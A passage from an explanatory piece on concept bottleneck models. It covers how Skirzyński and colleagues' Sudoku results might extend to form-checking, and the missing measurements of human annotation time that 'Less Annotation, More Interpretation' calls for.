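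The typed decision models that companies now sell are a closer example, since Skirzyński and colleagues class them as CBMs. Government agencies also use models to check whether forms contain all mandatory sections. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their Sudoku results to apply to these checks because a valid form, like a valid board, must meet many conditions at once, but they haven't tested this on real forms.

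The most important missing measurement is how long the human work takes. The break-even example assumes that a check takes as long as a label, and the Sudoku experiment counts rules instead of minutes. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* calls for prospective studies of annotation time before anyone claims that its method reduces clinicians' workload. A hospital could get a first estimate by timing its own staff on a few hundred stored cases, including the time to open each one.
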